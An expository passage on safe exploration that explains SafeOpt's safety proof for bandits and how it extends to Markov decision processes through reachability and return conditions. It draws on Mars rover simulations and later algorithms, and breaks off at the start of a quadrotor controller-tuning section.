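# Do Safe Exploration Guarantees for Bandits Carry Over to Sequential Decision Making?

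## Safe exploration in bandits and what sequential problems add

Safe exploration is the study of how a learner can improve by trial and error when some trials could do harm. Most learning algorithms accept bad trials in order to gain information. That is tolerable in a simulator, but much less so when a trial means applying a new pattern of electrical stimulation to an injured spinal cord or flying a drone with untested settings. Some algorithms keep every trial safe with high probability. The clearest proofs of this are for simple problems called bandits, in which an action has no effect on what the learner can do next. Robots, vehicles and most other agents that act over time face a harder problem, because each action affects which actions and outcomes are possible later. Researchers disagree about how much of the bandit guarantee carries over to these sequential problems, and the disagreement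 is easiest to follow once the bandit proof is clear.

### A bandit with a safety threshold

In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks an action from the same set and sees a noisy reward. The set might contain five buttons or several thousand controller settings, but picking one never changes which actions are available later or their average rewards. An unknown function f gives the average reward of each action, and the learner wants to find an action with a high value of f in few trials.

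The safe version adds a second unknown function g, the safety function, and a known threshold h. An action x is safe if g(x) ≥ h. The learner must pick a safe action xₜ in every round t, including the first, although it initially knows g for only a few actions. This is a much stronger requirement than having only the final answer be safe. Bayesian optimization uses a probability model of an unknown function to search for its best input. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) distinguishes "constrained" Bayesian optimization, which may break the constraint during the search, from "safe" Bayesian optimization, which may not. Because measurements are noisy, a safe method can only guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ that no trial is unsafe, where δ is a failure probability that the user picks.

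Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, posed the problem in this form and introduced the SafeOpt algorithm to solve it. In their version, the safety constraint is that the reward itself must never drop below h. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, used separate functions for safety because safety and performance often conflict. For example, a robot's shortest path may run right past an obstacle. SafeOpt's way of deciding what is safe is still the most popular one in robotics and control, according to Stenger and colleagues, who list tests on quadrotors, legged robots and an inverted pendulum. However, most users set the width of its confidence bounds by rule of thumb, which often voids the formal guarantee.

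### How SafeOpt works

The algorithm begins with a safe seed S₀, a set of one or more actions that the user already knows to be safe. Without it, the first trial might be unsafe. For a robot, the seed can be a sluggish but stable controller that an engineer found in simulation.

The learner then needs a model of g that comes with a measure of its own uncertainty. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions such that the values at any finite set of actions have a joint normal distribution. The user supplies a kernel k(x, x′), which fixes how strongly the values at two actions vary together. With the usual kernels, nearby actions have strongly linked values and distant ones hardly any link. Before any data the mean is zero everywhere. After t measurements with noise variance ν², the mean and variance at an action x are

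μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + ν²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + ν²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here yₜ is the list of measurements, Kₜ holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried actions, kₜ(x) holds those between x and the tried actions, and I is the identity matrix. For example, suppose k(x, x) = 1, ν² = 0.01, and the learner has measured 1.3 at one action. Another action whose kernel value with the tried one is 0.9 now has mean 0.9 × 1.3 / 1.01, or about 1.16, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.45. An action with a kernel value of 0.1 has mean 0.13, and its standard deviation falls only to 0.995. A trial therefore gives information mostly about nearby actions.

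SafeOpt uses the model to build a confidence interval for each action, μₜ₋₁(x) ± √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x), where βₜ sets the width. Sui and colleagues take a value of βₜ from earlier bandit theory for which the intervals at all actions and in all rounds contain the true values together with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds if the unknown function is smooth enough for the kernel and the user knows a bound on how rough it can be, a condition that real users may not be able to meet. SafeOpt also intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so the resulting interval, from lₜ(x) to uₜ(x), never widens. Since lₜ(x) never falls, an action that SafeOpt has declared safe stays safe in later rounds.

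To reach actions that nobody has tried, SafeOpt relies on a further assumption, Lipschitz continuity: g cannot change by more than L per unit of distance, so |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for any two actions, where d is the distance between them and the user knows L. Take a certified action x′, one that is already in the safe set. In the worst case its value is l(x′), and in the worst case g falls from there at the steepest rate L. If the result is still above the threshold, x is safe too. This gives the rule

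l(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

and the new certified set Sₜ contains every action x that passes it for some x′ in the previous set Sₜ₋₁. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that also admits an action when its own lower bound lies above h. In practice, they note, one can rely on the intervals alone and do without L, at which point the kernel carries all the assumptions about smoothness.

SafeOpt chooses its next action from two kinds of certified action, expanders and maximizers. Expanders are actions that might enlarge the certified set. A certified action x is an expander if a reward as high as its upper bound u(x) would certify at least one new action, that is, if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some uncertified x′. Maximizers are actions that might be the best in the certified set, because their upper bound on the reward is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set. SafeOpt tries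 whichever expander or maximizer has the widest interval, updates the model, and repeats the process. It uses the optimistic upper bounds only to choose which certified action to try, while still relying on the lower bounds to decide which actions are safe.

The expanders matter because a greedy learner can get stuck. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that picks the certified action with the highest upper bound on reward. On 100 random functions over a 50 × 50 grid, with 100 different seeds for each, the simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes ignored unpromising actions near the edge of the certified set that would have led to better regions. These functions were constructed to satisfy the assumptions. The other two tests used recorded data, from film ratings and from spinal stimulation in rats. In the film test, a recommendation counted as safe if the user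 would rate it above the average of all ratings. For one user, starting from *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all safe, while the fourth suggestion of a standard bandit algorithm without safety rules, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt still made unsafe recommendations, though very rarely.

SafeOpt's benchmark is the best action in the safely reachable set. This set contains every action that a learner could certify as safe by starting from the seed, learning each value to within some error ε, applying the Lipschitz rule, and repeating until no new actions are added. The best action overall may lie outside this set, beyond a stretch of unsafe actions, so SafeOpt does not guarantee finding it. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tries no unsafe action and finds an action within ε of the benchmark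 after a finite number of rounds. The number of rounds grows with the size of the reachable set and roughly with 1/ε².

### The proof that every trial is safe

The safety half of the theorem has a short proof by induction. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives the central part in a few lines, and for a bandit it runs as follows.

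Let E be the event that the confidence intervals for all actions and rounds contain the true values of g. The choice of βₜ ensures that E has probability at least 1 − δ. This bound covers all rounds at once, which is stronger than a bound of 1 − δ for each round separately. The rest of the argument assumes that E has occurred and involves no further probability.

The seed is safe by assumption, so the claim "every action in Sₜ is safe" holds for t = 0. Suppose it holds for Sₜ₋₁, and take any action x in Sₜ. By the certification rule there is an action x′ in Sₜ₋₁ for which

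h ≤ lₜ(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ g(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ g(x).

The left inequality is the certification rule. The middle one holds because, on E, the lower bound does not exceed the true value. The right one follows from Lipschitz continuity. So g(x) ≥ h, and the claim holds for Sₜ as well. SafeOpt picks its next trial only from Sₜ, so that trial is safe.

The chain of inequalities uses x′ only through its lower bound. The seed is necessary because it supplies lower bounds of at least h before any measurements, and every later certificate depends on those bounds. The last sentence of the proof, about picking the trial, assumes that the learner can carry out any action in Sₜ regardless of what it did in the previous round, which is true by definition in a bandit.

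### Five actions

Let the actions be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, spaced 1 apart, with L = 0.5 and h = 0. The learner does not know the true values of g, which are 1.3, 1.0, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.3. Actions 0 to 3 are safe and action 4 is not. Neighbouring values never differ by more than 0.5, so the Lipschitz assumption holds. The seed is action 0.

The learner tries action 0 until the action's lower bound reaches 1.2. The rule then subtracts 0.5 from that bound for each unit of distance from action 0. Later the learner obtains a lower bound of 0.6 at action 2 and applies the rule from there.

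| Action | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value g | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Worst case from action 0 (1.2 − 0.5 × distance) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Worst case from action 2 (0.6 − 0.5 × distance) | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The bound at action 0 certifies actions 1 and 2 but not 3. Suppose the interval at action 2 runs from −0.1 to 1.5 and is the widest in the certified set. Action 2 is an expander because a true value of 1.5 would certify action 3 with a margin of 1.0 (1.5 − 0.5). It is also safe to try, even though its own interval extends below zero, because the bound at action 0 certifies it. After some trials, the interval has shrunk to between 0.6 and 0.8, and its lower end certifies action 3 with a margin of 0.1. Action 4 fails the test with a margin of −0.4.

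Action 3 has a true value of 0.2, so even perfect knowledge of it would guarantee only 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for action 4. Once the upper bound at action 3 drops below 0.5, no certified action is an expander any more, and the learner never tries action 4, even though it has not learned that action 4 is unsafe. If action 4's true value were 0.3, which the Lipschitz assumption also permits, SafeOpt would still never try it, even though it would be safe. Imprecise estimates can also stop the certified set from growing. A learner that knew each value only to within 0.25 could guarantee no more than 0.45 at action 2, and 0.45 − 0.5 is negative, so its certified set would end at action 2.

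Setting L too low is more harmful than measuring imprecisely. If the user had set L = 0.2, the bound of 0.6 at action 2 would have certified action 4 with a bound of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The learner could then have chosen action 4, whose true value is −0.3, even though all its confidence intervals were correct. The right-hand inequality in the proof would have been false.

The learner in this example also went directly from action 0 to action 2, and it could have gone back to action 0 at any time.

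### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a problem without that freedom. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a deterministic MDP, each action in each state leads to exactly one next state. A policy π gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, to take in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A bandit is the special case in which every action leads back to the same state.

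An episode is one run of the agent from a starting state, for a limited number of steps. A reset is an outside intervention that puts the agent back in a starting state, usually when the episode ends. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs one policy per episode, collects the data, and is reset before the next episode. Resets matter because an agent with a reliable reset can end an episode in a place from which it could not have returned on its own.

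Safety in an MDP can mean more than one thing. The nearest relative of the bandit demand is a constraint on each step: Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, require g(sₜ) ≥ h in every state the agent visits. The other common form is the constrained MDP, or CMDP. It adds a cost c(s, a) to each step and requires the policy to keep its expected total below a budget b:

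E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

The expectation is an average over possible runs, so a policy can meet a budget in expectation even if some runs go very badly. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 10 in the remaining one has an expected cost of 0.1, which meets a budget of 0.1. Murali and colleagues object to guarantees in expectation for this reason when a single violation can wreck the machine. But they also call their own step-by-step version a constrained MDP, so the name alone does not show which guarantee an algorithm provides.

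The passage from bandits to MDPs brings in three difficulties, and each threatens a different part of the induction.

When a problem has states, the learner may be unable to carry out the final step, picking its next trial from the certified set. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, draw both problems as graphs whose nodes are decisions. In a bandit an arrow joins every node to every other, while in a deterministic MDP the nodes are states and an arrow exists only where some action leads from one to the other. The Lipschitz rule does not depend on the arrows, so it may correctly certify a state that the agent cannot use because the only way in is through an uncertified one. Murali and colleagues call SafeOpt "essentially a bandit algorithm" for this reason. Berkenkamp and colleagues do let outside conditions vary between trials,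 such as a drone's battery level or required speed, but they assume that the learner already knows at least one safe choice for every condition it meets. If no such choice exists, the learner stops and asks an expert. That is reasonable when the condition is set from outside between trials, but in an MDP the agent's own actions produce the next state, and it can arrive in one where it knows of no safe action.

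The induction from Sₜ₋₁ to Sₜ assumes that the old set is still available, and irreversible moves can break that assumption. A bandit learner that runs out of promising options can repeat a seed action forever, and it can return to any certified action to measure it again, which is how the intervals shrink. An agent that has driven into a hole may have a large certified set and no way to reach any of it. Turchetta and colleagues tested this in a simulation with real terrain data from Mars, in which a rover must avoid steep slopes and the map contains a crater that it can enter but not leave. One of their comparison algorithms respected the safety threshold but ignored the need to get back. It soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target and explored hardly anything. Its sequence of moves was a mistake even though each certificate was valid and it had broken no safety constraint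 by then.

Delayed consequences can make the chain of inequalities insufficient to prove safety. In a bandit, g(x) captures the entire effect of action x on safety, and the agent receives the measurement before its next choice. In an MDP, the harm may come many steps later. The 2019 paper by Turchetta and colleagues gives an example in which a decision satisfies the constraint, but the graph then leaves the agent only a decision that may violate it. The inequalities still prove g(x) ≥ h for the first decision, but g measures only the present step, so they don't rule out the later violation. One could redefine g(x) as the safety of everything that follows x. Its value would then depend on what the agent does afterwards, and the measurement would come only at the end of the episode. The Lipschitz assumption would also become hard to defend, because two steering angles that differ by a degree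 can take a car past a tree or into it.

The main views differ in how they handle these three difficulties. Turchetta and colleagues apply the bandit rule to states and let the agent enter a certified state only if it can safely get there and back. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat a complete run of a controller as one trial, so a whole policy replaces the bandit action and the method no longer considers individual states. Another line of work assumes that every state offers at least one safe action, and certifies actions state by state. Some theorists hold that no agent can learn safely without outside help if there are traps, which are states from which it can never recover. In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace the Gaussian process, Wendl and colleagues add a penalty for the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost. They switch to a cautious older policy whenever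 the total would reach the allowed limit.

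## The case for certifying states that allow a safe return

Turchetta, Berkenkamp, Krause, Wachi and Sui extend the bandit approach to MDPs in the most direct way. They apply SafeOpt's safety test to states instead of actions. They also require that the agent can enter a state from states it already knows to be safe, and that it can return to them safely. With these two conditions on movement, the bandit proof carries over and gives a guarantee of the same form, but the agent must know in advance where each of its actions leads.

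### From five actions to a corridor

The five actions of the earlier example are now five cells in a corridor, numbered 0 to 4, with the same true safety values of 1.3, 1.0, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.3. The threshold is again 0 and L is 0.5. In cells 0, 1 and 2, the agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring cell. A one-way door leads from cell 2 to cell 3, where the only action moves the agent to cell 4.

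Action 3 was harmless in the bandit problem. Its true value is 0.2, the learner could certify it from the bound at action 2, and after trying it the learner could pick any other action. In the corridor, the agent satisfies the constraint while it is in cell 3 but must violate it at the next step, because its only move is into cell 4, which is unsafe. The certificate for 3 is correct in both versions, but in the corridor it is not enough to keep the agent safe.

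An anonymous reviewer of the 2016 paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why an agent should need to return to safe states if it is always in a safe state anyway. One reason is that a safe state may offer no safe action, as in cell 3. Even if the agent could wait in cell 3 forever without breaking the constraint, its exploration would end there because it would never measure another cell.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

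Turchetta and colleagues begin by defining what any algorithm could hope to explore if it could learn the safety function g only to within an error ε. They write f(s, a) for the state to which action a leads from state s. Three operators each take a set of states S and return another set:

R^safe_ε(S) = S ∪ { s : g(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in S }

R^reach(S) = S ∪ { s : s = f(s′, a) for some s′ in S and some action a }

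R^ret(S, T) = T ∪ { s in S : f(s, a) is in T for some action a }

R^safe is the Lipschitz rule from the bandit case, and R^reach adds every state the agent can reach from S in one move. R^ret collects the states in S from which one move leads into a target set T. Because a way back may take several moves, R^ret is applied repeatedly until it adds no more states. The resulting set, R̄^ret(S, T), contains every state from which the agent can get to T along a path of any length inside S.

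A state that the agent may visit must pass all three tests:

R_ε(S) = R^safe_ε(S) ∩ R^reach(S) ∩ R̄^ret(R^safe_ε(S), S)

Applying R_ε repeatedly to the seed S₀ until the set stops growing gives R̄_ε(S₀), the MDP version of the safely reachable set used as SafeOpt's benchmark.

The two movement conditions exclude different groups of safe states. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues) calls a group of safe states an "island" if unsafe states cut it off so that the agent cannot enter, and a "basin" if the agent can enter but not leave. Cell 3 is a single-cell basin.

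### How SafeMDP explores

A real agent does not know g, so the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, SafeMDP, uses the lower confidence bound lₜ(s′) in place of g(s′) − ε. In each round it computes two sets:

Sₜ = { s : lₜ(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in Ŝₜ₋₁ }

Ŝₜ = Sₜ ∩ R^reach(Ŝₜ₋₁) ∩ R̄^ret(Sₜ, Ŝₜ₋₁)

Sₜ is the set of states that pass the safety test. Ŝₜ is the subset that also passes the movement tests, and the agent chooses its measuring points only from Ŝₜ.

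Suppose the seed in the corridor is cell 0. Once measurements have raised the lower bound there to 1.2, cells 1 and 2 pass the safety test. Cell 2 is two moves away, so Ŝₜ gains cell 1 first and cell 2 a round later. When the agent later obtains a lower bound of 0.6 at cell 2, cell 3 passes the safety test by 0.1 and cell 4 fails it by 0.4. Cell 3 is also reachable in one move from cell 2. But its only action leads to cell 4, which is neither in the old set {0, 1, 2} nor in Sₜ, so no path through Sₜ leads back. Cell 3 therefore enters Sₜ but never Ŝₜ, and the agent stays on the near side of the door.

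Suppose that cell 4 had a second door leading back to cell 2, and that the cells were safer, so that the agent had a lower bound of 1.1 at cell 2. The Lipschitz rule would certify cell 3 with a margin of 0.6 and cell 4 with a margin of 0.1. Cell 3 would pass because the agent could go from 3 to 4 and back to 2. But the agent would have to certify this whole loop before taking the first step. It could not enter cell 3 and rely on a measurement there to certify cell 4, because Sₜ uses only the lower bounds of states in Ŝₜ₋₁.

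SafeMDP has no reward to maximize, so it drops SafeOpt's maximizers and measures only at expanders, the states in Ŝₜ that might help to certify a new state. Each round runs as follows:

1. Update the confidence intervals, Sₜ and Ŝₜ.
2. Pick the expander with the widest interval.
3. Find the shortest path to it through Sₜ with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths in a graph, and walk there.
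4. Take one noisy measurement.

The algorithm stops when no expanders are left or when all their intervals are narrower than ε. In the original corridor, with cell 3 already in Sₜ, only cell 4 is uncertified. An upper bound of 0.8 at cell 2 could not certify it, since 0.8 − 1.0 is negative. Once the intervals at cells 0 and 1 are narrow enough too, the algorithm stops.

Measuring where the interval is widest gains the most information from each measurement but ignores how far the robot must travel to take it. The reviewer who asked about returning also pointed out that the robot might go back and forth between two far ends of the map.

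### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Turchetta and colleagues needs the same assumptions about g as the bandit theorem: it is L-Lipschitz, and the user knows a bound on its roughness relative to the kernel. The seed must be safe, and the agent must be able to get from any seed state to any other without leaving the seed. A single state with an action that leads back to itself is enough. If βₜ, which sets the width of the confidence intervals, has the value that bandit theory prescribes, two statements hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Every state along the agent's path satisfies g(s) ≥ h, including those that it merely crosses on the way to a target. And after some finite number of measurements t₀,

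R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ Ŝ_t₀ ⊆ R̄₀(S₀).

The inclusion on the left means that SafeMDP finds every state that a learner with precision ε could safely explore. The one on the right means that it admits no state that perfect knowledge of the explored values would not justify. The number t₀ is at most t*, the smallest integer for which

t* / (β_t* · γ_t*) ≥ C · |R̄₀(S₀)| / ε².

Here γₜ is the most information that t measurements can give about g, and C depends only on the noise. The number of measurements therefore grows the same way it did for SafeOpt. A kernel that allows g to vary quickly makes γₜ larger and exploration slower.

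The proof that every state in Sₜ is safe is the same induction as for bandits, with Ŝₜ₋₁ as the set that supplies the lower bounds. A bandit learner can also carry out any trial in its certified set, which need not be true in an MDP. Turchetta and colleagues therefore prove a lemma showing that the agent can get from any state in Ŝₜ to any other, though it may have to pass through other states on the way. By the return test, a path through Sₜ leads from any state in Ŝₜ to some state in Ŝₜ₋₁. From there another path leads to Ŝₜ₋₂, and so on back to the seed. All of these paths stay inside Sₜ because the sets never shrink. The reachability test gives similar paths from the seed out to any state in Ŝₜ. Since the agent can move freely within the seed, it can join a path into the seed to a path out of it.

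The argument for complete exploration is by contradiction. Suppose Ŝₜ stops growing while some state of R̄_ε(S₀) is still missing. The agent keeps measuring the most uncertain expander, so after a finite number of measurements every expander's interval is narrower than ε. At least one missing state would pass all three tests for a learner who knew the values in Ŝₜ to within ε. The agent now has that precision at every expander, so it must already have added the state, which contradicts the assumption that the state is missing. Ŝₜ therefore keeps growing until it covers R̄_ε(S₀), and it can grow at most once for each state in R̄₀(S₀).

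### Known moves, unknown hazards

Every step of the lemma uses the transition function f. SafeMDP assumes that f is deterministic and that the agent knows it exactly, so the agent learns only g and computes reachability and returnability from a given map, without data or confidence bounds. If the map were wrong about a single door, a path the agent had certified as a way back might not exist. If moves had random outcomes, the condition "f(s, a) is in T" would have no clear meaning, because the same action could lead home one time and into cell 4 the next.

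Turchetta and colleagues concede that general MDPs are not deterministic, but argue that the safety function g can represent the uncertainty about the environment. In their Mars simulation, for example, the rover can move up, down, left or right from each square metre of ground. The transition function f is defined as if the ground were flat, so every neighbouring square is one move away, and the unknown slopes affect only g. Safety therefore has to depend on moves as well as places. To allow this, Turchetta and colleagues add an artificial state for each action in each state. The agent passes through it on the way to f(s, a), and the value of g there measures the safety of the move.

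The safety of a move from s to s′ is H(s) − H(s′), where H is height, and the threshold is −tan 25° times one metre. A move is therefore unsafe if it climbs more than about 47 centimetres, while any descent counts as safe. This makes the crater a basin, even though f makes no move irreversible. The rover may drive in only if it has already certified a climb back out.

This device can be used to check whether a move is safe only if the agent knows where the move will take it, which it doesn't if, for instance, its wheels slip sideways on sand. All the later algorithms in this line of work also assume that f is known and deterministic.

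### The Mars experiment

The test area measured 120 by 70 metres and came from a digital terrain model based on satellite images. The rover started on fairly flat ground. One corner of the area had a hill it could not climb, and another had the crater. The Mars Science Laboratory, the real rover the simulation was based on, can climb slopes of up to 30°, so the 25° threshold left some margin. Turchetta and colleagues compared SafeMDP with random exploration and with three variants that each lacked part of the method. Each ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe action.

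| Algorithm | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe action |
| Measures the most uncertain safe move, ignoring expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of that area |
| No return requirement | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target and explored hardly anything |
| No safety requirement | Crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move |
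| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The safety threshold alone therefore left the rover stuck, and the return requirement alone was no better. The rover without a safety requirement checked that it could get back, but it used a map that showed Mars as flat, where a return is possible from anywhere.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem. It used one piece of terrain and one starting area, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration. They also fixed βₜ at 2 instead of the much larger value in the theorem, so the absence of unsafe moves is an empirical result that the theorem did not guarantee. Another reviewer objected that the paper compared SafeMDP only with weakened versions of itself and with random moves, and not with an earlier method by Moldovan and Abbeel.

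### Adding a reward

SafeMDP only maps the safe region. But a rover is on Mars to visit interesting rocks, and mapping all the safe ground first may waste its time. SafeExpOpt-MDP, a 2018 algorithm by Wachi and colleagues, keeps the three tests and adds an unknown reward. The agent solves its planning problem twice, once as if all uncertain states were safe and once as if they were all unsafe. If the two plans differ a lot in value, finding out which of the uncertain states are safe is worthwhile. The agent always moves within the certified set, towards the state with the highest weighted average of the two values.

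In a simulation on 40 by 30 metres of Martian terrain with one rewarding region, this agent collected a reward of 36, compared with 5 for SafeMDP, while exploring less of the map (5.3% against 6.7%). An agent that knew both functions from the start collected 63. On a larger map of the area around Holden Crater, a former candidate landing site, this agent collected 67, SafeMDP collected 0, and the agent that knew both functions collected 458. SafeMDP ignores reward, so it is not hard to beat on that measure, and 67 is far below 458. The theorem is also modest, since it shows that the agent's objective converges to a mixture of the optimistic and pessimistic values, not that its policy comes close to the best safe one.

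Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved the stronger result by separating learning which states are safe from seeking reward. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the certified set in the same way as SafeMDP. Once the set is fixed, the agent can ignore uncertainty about safety and look for reward inside the set with standard methods that favour states whose reward might be high. After a finite number of steps, with high probability, the value of its policy is within a stated error of V*, the value of the best policy inside the safely learnable set. As in the bandit case, there may be better policies that pass through states the agent can never certify. Wachi and Sui's bound is larger than that of Turchetta and colleagues by a factor equal to the diameter of the MDP, because it counts every move rather than only measurements.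 The diameter is the number of steps needed to get between the two states furthest apart.

Strictly separating exploration from collecting reward still makes the agent map everything first, so Wachi and Sui add a rule for stopping early. The agent plans as if every certified state gives the lowest reward consistent with its confidence bounds and every uncertain state gives the highest. If the best policy under these assumptions stays inside the certified set, more exploration cannot increase its reward. For example, if the certified cells give at least 0.8 per step and no uncertain cell can give more than 0.7, the agent can stop exploring. A more practical version also weights each uncertain state by the probability that it is safe, but this version has no proof of near-optimality. Neither stopping rule affects safety.

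On a 40 × 30 grid of Martian terrain, SNO-MDP with the practical rule earned 81% of the reward of an agent with full information from the start. It earned 78% with the provable rule. Without early stopping it earned 49%, less than the 59% earned by the older SafeExpOpt-MDP, which has no near-optimality theorem, so most of the practical gain came from stopping early. SafeMDP earned 34%. None of the algorithms took an unsafe action, which is some evidence that the three tests still work when the agent has a goal other than exploring.

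### When safe states do not stay safe

All of these proofs rely on the certified set never shrinking. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) considers a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where a state is safe only while there is enough light. A bandit learner with this problem would have to keep renewing its certificates, but for an agent that moves, the return condition no longer makes sense, because the set Ŝₜ₋₁ it can return to may be dark by the time it arrives.

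The agent needs to move into Ŝₜ₊₁, the set of states that will be safe when it makes that move. But Ŝₜ₊₁ depends on Ŝₜ, the set it is trying to compute. The method avoids this circularity by using a conservative substitute for Ŝₜ₊₁. It assumes that the safety of any state changes by at most a known amount Lₜ per time step, and includes only states that would still be safe at time t + 1 if safety fell everywhere at that rate. In the corridor with Lₜ = 0.05, a lower bound of 0.6 at cell 2 would guarantee 0.5 two steps later. After 13 steps it would guarantee less than 0, and by this rule alone the agent could no longer count even cell 2 as safe without a new measurement.

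The resulting algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, made no unsafe move in 100 runs on random 20 × 20 grids. A version that treated safety as constant failed in 36 of them. On a map of one square kilometre of lunar terrain, interpolated from five images, ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions and the other version took 17. Because it was cautious, ST-SafeMDP identified only 43% of the safe states on the grids and 24% on the lunar map.

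The guarantee is also weaker than SafeMDP's. If the agent picks its next state from the certified set, that state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the set will always contain a state the agent can reach in one move. Wachi and colleagues say only that their method reduces the risk of getting stuck. They also exclude hazards that are either present or absent, such as rocks and cliffs, and hazards that appear suddenly. The Lipschitz rule is of little use against these, because the state next to a cliff edge may look perfectly safe.

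### A faster estimator

Gaussian processes also limit problem size, because each update involves a matrix with one row for every measurement so far, and computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSafe-MDP, the algorithm of Murali and colleagues, keeps the three tests and the two-phase plan of SNO-MDP but replaces the Gaussian process with a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements that gives zero weight to any further away than a chosen distance λ.

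Since there are finitely many states, the agent can store a few running totals for each one. A new measurement changes the totals only for states within distance λ, so an update takes the same time after ten thousand measurements as after ten. In the simplest version all measurements within λ have equal weight. With n of them near a state, the half-width of the confidence interval is

Lλ + (σ/n) · √(1 + n) · √(2 ln(2|S| √(1 + n) / δ)),

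where σ bounds the size of the noise and |S| is the number of states. The second part shrinks as measurements accumulate. The first part, Lλ, does not, because it allows for the error from averaging over neighbours whose true values differ. Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05 on a grid of 400 cells. With these settings the half-width is about 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it can never fall below 0.08.

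With these intervals, the usual induction proves that g(sₜ) ≥ h at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires a known Lipschitz constant but no bound on roughness relative to a kernel, so its assumptions are milder than those of SNO-MDP. The permanent error Lλ weakens the reward guarantee. The final policy's total discounted reward is within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's, where γ is the discount factor and β̄ is a target half-width that must exceed Lλ. With γ = 0.99 and the settings above, this bound exceeds 16, while the highest possible total is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

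Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain. CoLSafe-MDP took 0.79 seconds of computing time for exploration and 35.04 seconds for the reward phase, compared with 10.73 and 75.85 seconds for SNO-MDP. CoLSafe-MDP had no safety violations, while SNO-MDP had one during exploration. CoLSafe-MDP also reached a higher mean reward (0.981 compared with 0.567), which Murali and colleagues attribute to its larger certified set.

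The size of that set is doubtful, however. The results list 1,979 certified states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but a 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and a sixth of those were unsafe. The claim that the new algorithm finds nearly three times as many safe states therefore cannot be right as stated. The run times don't depend on this count. The violation figures come from runs that reused the value L = 0.08 from the synthetic grid, and Murali and colleagues did not report checking it against the real slopes. If the terrain is rougher than that value allows, the theorem does not apply to this experiment, and luck or tuning explains the zero violations.

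CoLSafe-MDP also expands its certified set more cautiously and needs more iterations than SNO-MDP, as its authors acknowledge. They argue that the faster computation more than makes up for this. That is convincing in a simulation, where a step takes only computing time. But a real rover has to drive to each measuring point, and saving a few seconds of computation may not justify a longer drive.

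## The case for certifying whole policies

Resetting an agent after every episode turns its task back into a bandit problem, with whole policies as the actions. The learner picks a policy, runs it from the starting state for H steps, and observes the total reward and cost. After the reset it can pick any other policy, so SafeOpt applies without testing whether the agent can reach a state or return from it. The episode totals also include every delayed effect that appears before the episode ends.

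In the corridor, let a policy's safety be the lowest safety value among the cells the agent visits in one episode, starting from cell 0. The policy "walk to cell 2 and wait" scores 0.7. The policy "keep walking right" scores −0.3 if an episode lasts four moves, because the agent ends up in cell 4. With three moves, it scores 0.2 and is safe, because the reset takes the agent out of cell 3 before it steps into cell 4.

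### Tuning a drone's controller

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a small commercial quadrotor. Their policy was a simple control law for one horizontal direction:

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂ẋ

Here x is the drone's position, r its target position, ẋ its velocity, and u the target pitch angle that the controller outputs. SafeOpt tuned only the two gains, k₁ and k₂. Its search grid contained 10,000 combinations with both gains between −0.6 and 0.1, including some that would certainly have crashed the drone.

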